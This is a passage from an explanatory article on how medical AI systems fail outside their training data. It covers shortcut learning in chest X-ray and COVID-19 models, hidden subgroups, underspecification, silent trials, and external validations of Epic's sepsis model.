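| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the network did equally well on internal and external tests. The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the internal result, but every unbalanced network did worse in Indiana than the balanced one. A developer who saw only the internal column would choose the network in the top row, which has the lowest external result.

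The evidence for the pattern is stronger than for its exact size. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the true value of its AUROC, estimated at 0.815, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital showed no clear drop on the Indiana images. The labels also differed, since the Mount Sinai labels counted a report as positive even if it only raised the possibility of pneumonia.

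In a clinic, the drop in performance would mean more false alarms. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the internal test and 77% in Indiana.

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

In the two-hospital data, each hospital had patients with and without pneumonia. But early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in a journal in 2021). Any difference between the collections, however trivial, then predicts the label perfectly.

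Researchers rebuilt a typical training set of this kind, with 408 positive images gathered from scientific articles and websites and negatives drawn from 112,120 NIH images. Networks trained on it did very well on images held back from the same two collections, but a network could have classified all of those images correctly just by recognising which collection each came from. The trained networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

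DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models lost as much, so the size of the network did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs, but performance still dropped when the team counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. It also dropped when the team trained models on the Spanish images and tested them on the first set, although the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

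To find the cues, the team mapped the pixels that most influenced each output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left-right markers, the image corners or the position of the shoulders. The researchers then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative image. This multiplied the negative patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and cut the positive patient's to about 1/280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. These swaps are stronger evidence than the maps because they test how changing a cue affects the output, but the figures come from a single pair of images.

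Even the Spanish test may have overstated how well the networks detected COVID-19. Other networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) in both sets of images. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can rely on it and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. The half of that performance lost in the Spanish test supports most of their conclusion, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts that also worked on the Spanish images.

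These networks probably harmed few patients, if any. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, DeGrave thought that doctors rarely or never used such models in care, partly because they diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Several hospitals had installed at least one model, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. Later researchers planned for confounding from the start. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* trained models on one British collection, then tested them at a separate hospital trust in Leeds and on Spanish images. It also varied which Leeds patients counted as positive to check for confounding by other kinds of pneumonia.

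### Larger models and attempts to remove shortcuts

Since then, many developers have moved to foundation models, which one team trains on a very large collection of images and other teams adapt to their own tasks. The shift revived hope that more data would solve the problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that these models can still learn shortcuts, although they need fewer labelled cases and perform better overall.

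Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined one such model, MedCLIP, which was originally trained on chest X-rays and medical text. Its AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.839, but its predicted risks were poorly calibrated and too confident. The team tested whether it relied on chest drains, tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and that therefore mark patients who already have the diagnosis. The AUROC was only slightly higher for patients with a drain (0.840) than for those without (0.812). The drain labels were also unreliable, as three of the five images that the team inspected by eye showed a drain but were labelled as having none. These results alone are weak evidence that MedCLIP relied on drains, but Pedersen and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which six models of this type all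 did better on images with drains.

Attempts to remove shortcuts change either the data or the model. The simplest approach is to rebalance the data. Suppose a training set has 90 men and 10 women with fluid around the lungs, and 10 men and 90 women without it. If the developers repeat images from the two smaller groups until all four groups have 90 images, sex no longer predicts the label. But the network still trains on images from only ten different women with the condition, because repeating images adds no new patients.

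Another approach splits the network's internal summary of an image into two parts, one for the disease and one for the shortcut. Training minimises the usual error plus λ times a measure of how strongly the two parts depend on each other. A larger λ separates them more strictly but can reduce accuracy on the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several versions on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Removing the shortcut helped most when it had been strong in training, and combining a split network with rebalancing gave the best results.

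*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* instead corrects the predicted risks and can leave the large model unchanged. In the two invented hospitals, 30% and 1% of patients have pneumonia. If the lungs in an image show signs that multiply the odds by four, a network that uses the hospital as a cue gives a risk of 63% at the first and 4% at the second. If both hospitals are instead assigned a common starting rate of 10%, the same lungs give a risk of 31% at either one. The drawback is that 63% may be the right figure for a patient at the first hospital. The method's developers report that it beat all the alternatives by large margins in tests on the chest-drain shortcut.

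There is much less evidence that removing shortcuts helps at new hospitals. Müller and Berens took their test images from the same collections as their training images, so their results show that a network can still perform well when a known association weakens or reverses, but don't show how it would perform with another hospital's scanners and patients. Pedersen and colleagues warn that shortcuts differ between data sets, and they cite a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust. Rebalancing also fails when every positive image comes from one collection, as in the early COVID-19 sets, because the other collection has no positive images to resample. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images in the same way as the images the model will later receive, which prevents the problem but may take too long in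 a new epidemic.

All of these corrections also require someone to know what the shortcut is. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which department of Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray, and it correctly classified all 5,805 test images from the wards and all 449 from the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%, so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia even within one hospital. The team had to look through the images by hand to discover that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

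## 2019 to 2022: how average test results hid failures in particular patients

Looking through images by hand also exposed a problem in the NIH chest X-rays that COVID-19 researchers later used. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network that looked for 14 conditions in these images, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's mistakes, noticed that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no chest drain, and recorded which of the test cases had one. The AUROC was 0.87 for all cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

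A patient with a drain is usually out of danger, but an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed it. The overall figure did not show this because 80% of the cases in the test had a drain. Alerts were also right only 60% of the time for patients without a drain, compared with 90% for patients with one.

The three AUROCs are slightly inconsistent. If the team had compared both groups with the same images of patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUROC would be 0.91, the weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs, so some images or labels probably differed between the calculations. This discrepancy is small compared with the 0.17 gap between the groups, which is also much wider than the gap Pedersen and colleagues later found in MedCLIP.

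Patients without a drain are a *hidden subgroup*, a clinically distinct set of patients inside a broader label whose results nobody reports separately.

### Finding hidden subgroups

The radiologist's method was *error auditing*, in which a reviewer looks through a model's wrong outputs for something they have in common. The reviewer doesn't need to list in advance the kinds of patient the model might fail on, but does have to recognise the pattern, and a rare form of a disease may produce only two or three errors.

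In *schema completion*, experts decide in advance which subgroups matter and label the test cases accordingly. This takes a lot of work. The experts can list only the subgroups they think of, which was also the weakness of the rule-based programs, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used this method on X-rays of hips and limbs.

| X-ray task | Group | Share of positive cases | Result |
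|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | All | 100% | AUROC 0.87 |
| | With a drain | 80% | AUROC 0.94 |
| | Without a drain | 20% | AUROC 0.77 |
| Abnormal limb | All | 100% | AUROC 0.91 |
| | Metal hardware, such as screws | 11% | AUROC 0.98 |
| | Worn joints | 43% | AUROC 0.76 |
| Hip fracture | All | 100% | Sensitivity 98.1% |
| | Neck of the thigh bone | 13% | Sensitivity 91.1% |
| | Subtle fractures | 6% | Sensitivity 90.0% |

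The hip network missed about 12 of 643 fractures. About seven of those 12 were in the neck of the thigh bone, where only 81 of the 643 fractures occurred. Walking on such a fracture can displace it and cut off the blood supply to the top of the bone, so a patient whose fracture is missed may need a hip replacement instead of a small operation.

The poor result for worn joints is partly due to faulty labels. Only 60% of the images with worn joints were labelled "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with a fracture. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues think the poor result is unlikely to matter in practice, because worn joints are rarely unexpected and seldom cause rapid complications. The size of a gap in AUROC is a poor guide to the harm it can do, since the AUROC was 0.15 below the overall figure for worn joints but only 0.10 below it for lungs without a drain.

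A program can also do the searching by *clustering*, which sorts images into groups that the network represents in similar ways. A reviewer then examines the group with the most errors. In the pneumothorax test, 17% of the cases in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group, which would have given a reviewer a strong hint. On the limb X-rays, the two groups had nearly the same share of images with metal hardware and of images with worn joints. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so the network may represent images in the same way even if they differ in a detail that causes errors.

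### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a disease, of whom 950 have the typical form and 50 an atypical one. A system that detects 95% of the typical cases and 40% of the atypical ones has an overall sensitivity of about 92%. If it missed every atypical case, its sensitivity would still be about 90%. A developer who had hoped for 95% would see a shortfall of a few points and might attribute it to a slightly harder test set.

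Reporting results separately for a subgroup helps only if the subgroup is large enough. Suppose the test set has ten atypical cases and the system detects them all. A system that misses 26% of atypical cases would still detect all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). This result therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the system misses one atypical patient in four.

To rule out a miss rate above 5%, a team needs to test the system on 59 atypical cases without a miss, or on 93 if the system misses one. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 cases without a miss. If one case in 20 is atypical, the team needs 1,180 patients with the disease to expect 59 atypical ones. If one patient in 100 has the disease, the team has to collect records from 118,000 people. To expect 59 cases of a three-way combination found in one patient in 8,000, it would need 472,000 patients with the disease.

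Dividing the results too finely causes false alarms. A team that checks 40 subgroups, each at the usual 5% significance level, should expect about two to look different by chance even if the system works equally well in all of them.

### Equal scores from different models

A subgroup result describes one trained model. Another model from the same data, with the same average score, may fail in other patients.

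Suppose a model predicts kidney injury by adding points for two signs. One is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and the other is a blood test taken at night. At the training hospital, doctors order night tests for exactly the patients whose creatinine is rising, so the two signs always occur together. If four points is the best total for these patients, any two numbers that add up to four fit the data equally well, and models that use different pairs get the same score on every test set from that hospital. At a hospital that never tests at night, a patient with rising creatinine gets four points from a 4 + 0 model, two from a 2 + 2 model and none from a 0 + 4 model.

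This is an example of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for it in systems intended for real use. They trained each system several times on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers training starts from. They confirmed that the copies scored almost equally on the standard test, then ran *stress tests*, which use specially chosen inputs to check a particular aspect of a model's behaviour.

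The team tested ten copies of one network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' AUROCs varied more on the stress test, which used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, than on the standard test. The stress test had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the team calculated that sampling alone would produce a difference in spread this large less than 1% of the time. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one, so a clinic with that camera would get different risk estimates depending on which copy it used.

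The evidence from skin images is weaker. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. The variation was hard to explain by chance in only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory.

The kidney example above simplifies their third medical case, which used records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Every six hours, the model estimated the risk of acute kidney injury over the next 48 hours. The team trained 15 versions, using three network designs with five random seeds each. On the standard test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the scores fell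 and varied more between versions.

Two of these versions differed only in their seed, but one reacted far more strongly to the changes. The changes also pushed many predictions across the alert threshold, mostly at different times or in different patients for each version. A hospital choosing between two apparently equal models could pick one that warns late, or not at all, about a patient with failing kidneys. The test is somewhat artificial, since kidney function does vary over the day and some response to the time may be justified.

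The medical experiments used few copies, so a larger experiment on everyday photographs gives a better idea of how much accuracy can vary between copies. Fifty copies of a standard network had a mean accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than 20-fold, to 2.4 points.

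In an underspecified case, a safer model may score just as well on the standard test, unlike in the asthma problem that Caruana and colleagues described, where removing the misleading pattern would worsen the score. D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time of day, and it matched the others on the standard test, so developers who know which cue to remove may be able to do so without lowering the score. But a stress test result applies only to the trained copy that was tested, so a supplier that retrains its model has to run the tests again.

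### When one missed case matters more than another

Suppose two systems read the X-rays of 1,000 patients with pneumothorax, of whom 800 have been treated with a drain and 200 are untreated. System A misses 40 treated patients and 90 untreated ones. System B misses 120 treated patients and ten untreated ones. Each misses 130 patients in total, so both have a sensitivity of 87%. But if a miss does 50 times as much harm in an untreated patient, whose treatment it delays, as in a treated one, the total harm is 4,540 units for A and 620 for B. AUROC also ignores this difference, because it gives every pair of patients equal weight.

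Developers could weight errors by their likely harm, but they would need to know the right weights. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, published in 2018, took a step towards this. It describes a tool for moving possible emergencies to the front of the queue at night, and warns against relying on it for small pneumothoraces. Size is a sensible guide to harm for most patients, but a ventilator can force more air through the leak and quickly turn a small pneumothorax into an emergency.

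Plain accuracy is even less informative when a finding is rare. If five of 100 X-rays show a pneumothorax, a model that labels every X-ray negative is 95% accurate. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is only 50%. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* (2026) tested language models that accept images on X-rays from intensive care. For pneumothorax, their mean balanced accuracy was 50% on both good and poor images, while experienced intensive-care doctors averaged 77% on good images and 99% on poor ones. Few of these X-rays showed a pneumothorax, so the exact figures are uncertain. Balanced accuracy would still not distinguish systems A and B, because it also counts every missed case equally.

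### Subgroup reports and stress tests before release

Reporting results by subgroup would have exposed the pneumothorax problem if the data had recorded which patients had a drain. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to mark subgroups within their test sets, such as by patient characteristics or scanning equipment, and notes that this requires the right background data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always match the categories developers already have.

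Many public reports on AI devices do not break results down even by age or sex. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public documents for 903 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to August 2024. The documents included a clinical performance study for 505 devices. They gave information by sex for 145 of these and by age for 117, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. Companies may have run more subgroup analyses than the public documents include. The problem seems to have continued, as Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, still list missing subgroup analyses among the main weaknesses in the oversight of hospital AI. Even a table by age and sex, though, would probably not have revealed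 the difference between patients with and without a drain.

Stress tests can find failures that ordinary testing can miss. One type changes a single detail of a case and checks whether the output changes as it should. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the left-right markers on two X-rays. Running the model on the same patient with and without asthma would have exposed the asthma error, because the predicted risk of death would have fallen when asthma was added. But someone has to think of testing asthma and know whether it should raise or lower the risk. An edited record or image may also differ from any real patient's, so a model can pass the test and still fail in the clinic.

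### Testing at other hospitals

External validation at several hospitals can reveal that a system relies on a particular scanner or on local habits. It also supplies more rare cases. If ten hospitals each contribute ten atypical patients and the system misses none of the 100, the test can rule out a miss rate above 3%, compared with 26% for one hospital's ten patients alone. Each hospital has to identify its atypical patients for this calculation, because otherwise their results are averaged with everyone else's.

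Testing a model at another hospital also does not expose failures caused by practices that hospitals share. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a test set from another hospital may well contain mostly treated patients too.

*Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study of the AI devices that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2020. The study found that companies had tested many of them at only one or two sites. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a 2026 review, reports similar gaps in more recent research. Most of the studies it covers lacked a clearly independent, external group of patients to test on. Where researchers did test on several data sets or subgroups, performance often varied between them.

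### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, a model runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its outputs. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran one for a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which children with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that will need surgery. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report that the model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. In the silent trial, from August to December 2020, its AUROC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

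The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100%. A report of sensitivity alone would have shown a perfect result.

The new patients were younger, and their obstructions were more often on the right. Adjusting the model for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached 0.92 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys. No test on the original images could have revealed this fault, because they were all JPEGs.

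Kwong and colleagues then broke down the results by sex, affected side, ultrasound machine and postcode. They took a sensitivity above 90% in each group as support for the model's safety, but some of the groups were tiny. The second trial included six obstructed kidneys in girls, and the model detected all six. They report a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, yet six cases without a miss are consistent with a true miss rate as high as 39%. For children with both kidneys swollen, the sensitivity of 100% comes from a single obstructed kidney.

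Short evaluations make failures in atypical patients even harder to detect. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* covers hospital models that predict when patients will deteriorate, and the silent evaluations it found lasted 4.4 months on average. A hospital that treats 300 patients a year with some condition would see 110 of them in that time. If one in 20 is atypical, the evaluation would include only five or six atypical patients.

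A silent trial would not have caught the asthma error either, because clinicians who do not see the model's outputs would still send patients with asthma to intensive care.

Even so, silent trials are probably the best of these tests for finding faults in the flow of data, and they pose little risk to patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found wide differences in terminology and reporting, and no formal guidance on how to run them. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the kidney study, leads an international project to prepare such guidance. She said in the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like silent trials to become mandatory.

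Companies can bring most devices to market in the United States without a silent trial. About 97% of the devices that Windecker and colleagues examined went through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Only 53 of the 903 devices, or 6%, had a documented study on new patients, and the count does not show how many of those studies were silent trials. The true share with a study on new patients is probably higher, because another 259 studies did not state their design. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts it at about 29% for radiology devices. Evidence of benefit to patients is much rarer, as reported in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

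Windecker and colleagues also found that 30% of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of those still available. This fits the idea that testing catches faults before release, but it is weak evidence. Two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, and a device can be recalled for a fault unrelated to its AI.

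## 2020 to 2024: failures found after deployment

Companies had tested few devices on new patients before release, so many faults emerged only when clinics began using them. One early case was a Google neural network that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything, so Thailand runs a national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the network with human graders on 25,326 images from that programme, all clear enough to grade.

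### Eye screening in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the network. Under the old procedure, a nurse looked at each photograph and then sent it to an eye specialist. The new system could give a result on the spot, but only if the photograph was good enough. Retinal cameras work best in a dark room, where the pupil opens wide, but many clinics had no room that staff could darken. In the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse could see no sign of disease. The 2019 test could not have revealed this problem, because it left out images that nobody could grade.

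When the system rejects a photograph, the failure is visible because the nurse knows the patient has no result. Suppose 100 patients with diabetic eye disease come for screening, and the system rejects the photographs of 20 and detects 90% of the cases among the other 80. It finds 72 cases. The other eight are silent failures, because those patients go home with a normal result. A looser quality check would give some of the 20 a result, but it would probably also increase the number of missed cases, because networks are less reliable on poor images. Diabetic eye disease usually progresses slowly enough for a patient to wait a week or two for a specialist, so a strict check is sensible here. But it protects only patients who make the second trip, and those who cannot afford the journey are no better off than those whose disease the system missed.

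*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a larger study in the Thai programme, with 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The network was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. This is good evidence that it can work in practice, but retina specialists also checked every image as a precaution. A clinic that adopts the network to save specialists' time would not have that protection.

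### Sepsis alerts in the first months of COVID-19

The Thai clinics differed from the laboratory from the first day, but in 2020 the pandemic changed the patients at hospitals where models were already running. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. They write that the pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This was a concept shift, because COVID-19 also causes fever, which made a high temperature weaker evidence of bacterial infection than it had been in the training data.

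Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared a sepsis model's alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, the model raised 953 alerts a day among 10,159 inpatients. Three weeks after it, the model raised 1,363 alerts a day among 6,634 inpatients, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

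Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. If none of those patients would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would still have produced 953 alerts a day, a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients. Nobody checked how many of these extra alerts were correct. More than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were deteriorating. Even those alerts were of limited use, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics do not treat a virus.

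Michigan acted within three to four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission because nurses complained about the number of alerts. If the pandemic had lowered the scores instead, there would have been fewer alerts and probably no complaints, since staff do not notice missing alerts.

### How Epic built its sepsis model

Epic released the model, a logistic regression, in 2018. A penalty kept the weight on each factor small so that the model would not fit chance patterns. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and tested it on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The model came with Epic's records software, which 56% of US hospitals and health systems used, and hundreds of hospitals used the model itself. Wong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that health systems commonly adopt such tools without first testing them on their own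 patients.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the model's weaknesses to its labels. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. It also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan evaluation, said that Epic had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. For a patient like Mrs Dunne, whose doctor blamed dehydration until the evening, the training data would put the start of sepsis at 20:30.

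### The Michigan validation and Epic's reply

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the most influential external test of Epic's sepsis model. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. A hospitalisation counted as sepsis if it met public surveillance criteria, or if it had diagnostic codes together with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

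Epic's sepsis model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations at a threshold of 6, which is within the company's recommended range. These included 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess eight of them to find one case. The model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations and caught slightly less than twice as many sepsis cases as flagging the same number at random would have.

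According to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, only 183 of the 843 flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics, so most did not need the warning. The hospital would have to assess about 38 flagged patients, with or without sepsis, to find one whose treatment the alert might have brought forward.

Epic disputed the findings. In the statement Jercich reported, the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals must do before live use. It also said their threshold suited a rapid response team, which wants to assess many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic also pointed to a preprint from the University of Colorado's health system, which found the model more accurate than the warning score in use there. Epic also stressed the 183 patients,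 whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

The 183 are a real benefit, though they took a lot of staff time. The point about the threshold is weaker, because a higher threshold would have cut the false alarms but missed even more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. Changing the threshold also wouldn't change the AUROC of 0.63.

Epic had a better case on the definition of sepsis. Singh said the company's analysis was not wrong and the two sides disagreed about when sepsis starts. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues supports this, since it defined sepsis by diagnostic codes and found an AUROC of 0.83. Both results can be correct. A hospital can use the higher figure to forecast its bills, but to treat patients sooner it needs to know how well the model performs before anyone has recognised the sepsis.

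### Scores that depend on clinicians' suspicion

The original model used antibiotics as an input. If Mrs Dunne's hospital had been running it, the antibiotic order at 20:30 would have raised her score. If the start of her sepsis was recorded as 21:00, a tester would credit the model with half an hour's warning, although the intensive-care doctor had already made the diagnosis.

As an extreme example of how much this can inflate a result, suppose a model uses only whether anyone has ordered a blood culture. By the time sepsis officially begins, 80% of patients with sepsis have an order, compared with 10% of other patients. If one patient is drawn at random from each group, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 72% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9), and the two scores tie in another 26%. Ties count as half right, so the AUROC is 0.85, which many hospitals would accept even though the model uses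 no data about the patient's body. Before the first order, all patients have the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models Before Onset of Treatment*, tested the original Epic sepsis model at Michigan after discarding the scores recorded once treatment had begun. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, according to Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes the result as no better than a coin toss.

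This test is harder than the usual one, which accounts for some of the drop. Clinicians treat the obvious cases soon after arrival, so more of the remaining scores come from patients whose sepsis is hard to see. The result doesn't prove that the model only reflected what doctors had already decided. But Epic said in 2021 that the model was meant to find the patients who are harder to recognise, and for them it showed no ability to tell high risk from low.

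Tests elsewhere also found that the warnings came late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median lead time of zero minutes. HealthITAnalytics describes another study, in which the model outperformed three simple bedside scores but its warnings still came too late to help with decisions. By contrast, Epic told TechTarget that the model could identify sepsis up to four hours before clinicians did. This may be true of some patients, but four hours is the best case.

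### Independent tests of the revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Its labels follow the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Its inputs still include the drugs staff have given. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

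| Evaluation | Version | Encounters | AUROC per encounter | Sensitivity | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | Original | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Original | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Revised, retrained locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2026 | Revised, retrained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
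| Tuttle and colleagues, 2026 | Revised, not retrained | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because both versions scored the same patients at four health systems. The revised model did better at every site and every threshold. It also depends less on clinicians' suspicion. When the researchers moved the endpoint earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the patients the model caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

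One result suggests that the timing problem has not completely gone. Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Performance did not fall when they kept only scores from before cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. However, a measure of precision that rises with the frequency of sepsis went up from 0.24 to 0.38, so the restricted group probably had a higher proportion of patients with sepsis. This different mix of patients may explain part of the drop in AUROC.

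The overall AUROC was 0.89, but for patients admitted from the emergency department it was 0.75. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. As with the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, many of the patient pairs compared in the overall figure are therefore easy to rank. Most doctors can tell without software that someone with a sprained wrist is less likely to have sepsis than someone too ill to go home.

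The revised model's performance also varies between hospitals. To reach a sensitivity of 60%, the four health systems in the 2026 study needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. Michigan, which needed 14, would have missed many more cases if it had used the threshold of 37 from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Wong and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients before using it.

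The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless a count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as cases without a warning lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. Some of them were among the most urgent patients in the hospital, but clinicians had probably already suspected sepsis in most of them, because the criteria require a culture and antibiotics.

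Testing a model in live use can make it look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the criteria for sepsis. The alert then counts as correct partly because it fired. Sepsis rates at the four systems did not change after they adopted the new version, which suggests that the effect was small. But all four had already used the original alert, so any inflation from alerts in general would have been present in the earlier rates too.

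### What a shift's worth of alerts looks like

Tuttle and colleagues ran the revised model silently at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 with the usual method, which takes each patient's highest score. But staff respond to individual alerts, and the average AUROC was only 0.62 when the researchers checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a score within eight hours. Only 4% of scores above the threshold were right, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when the researchers muted alerts for eight hours after each one, as Mrs Dunne's hospital did.

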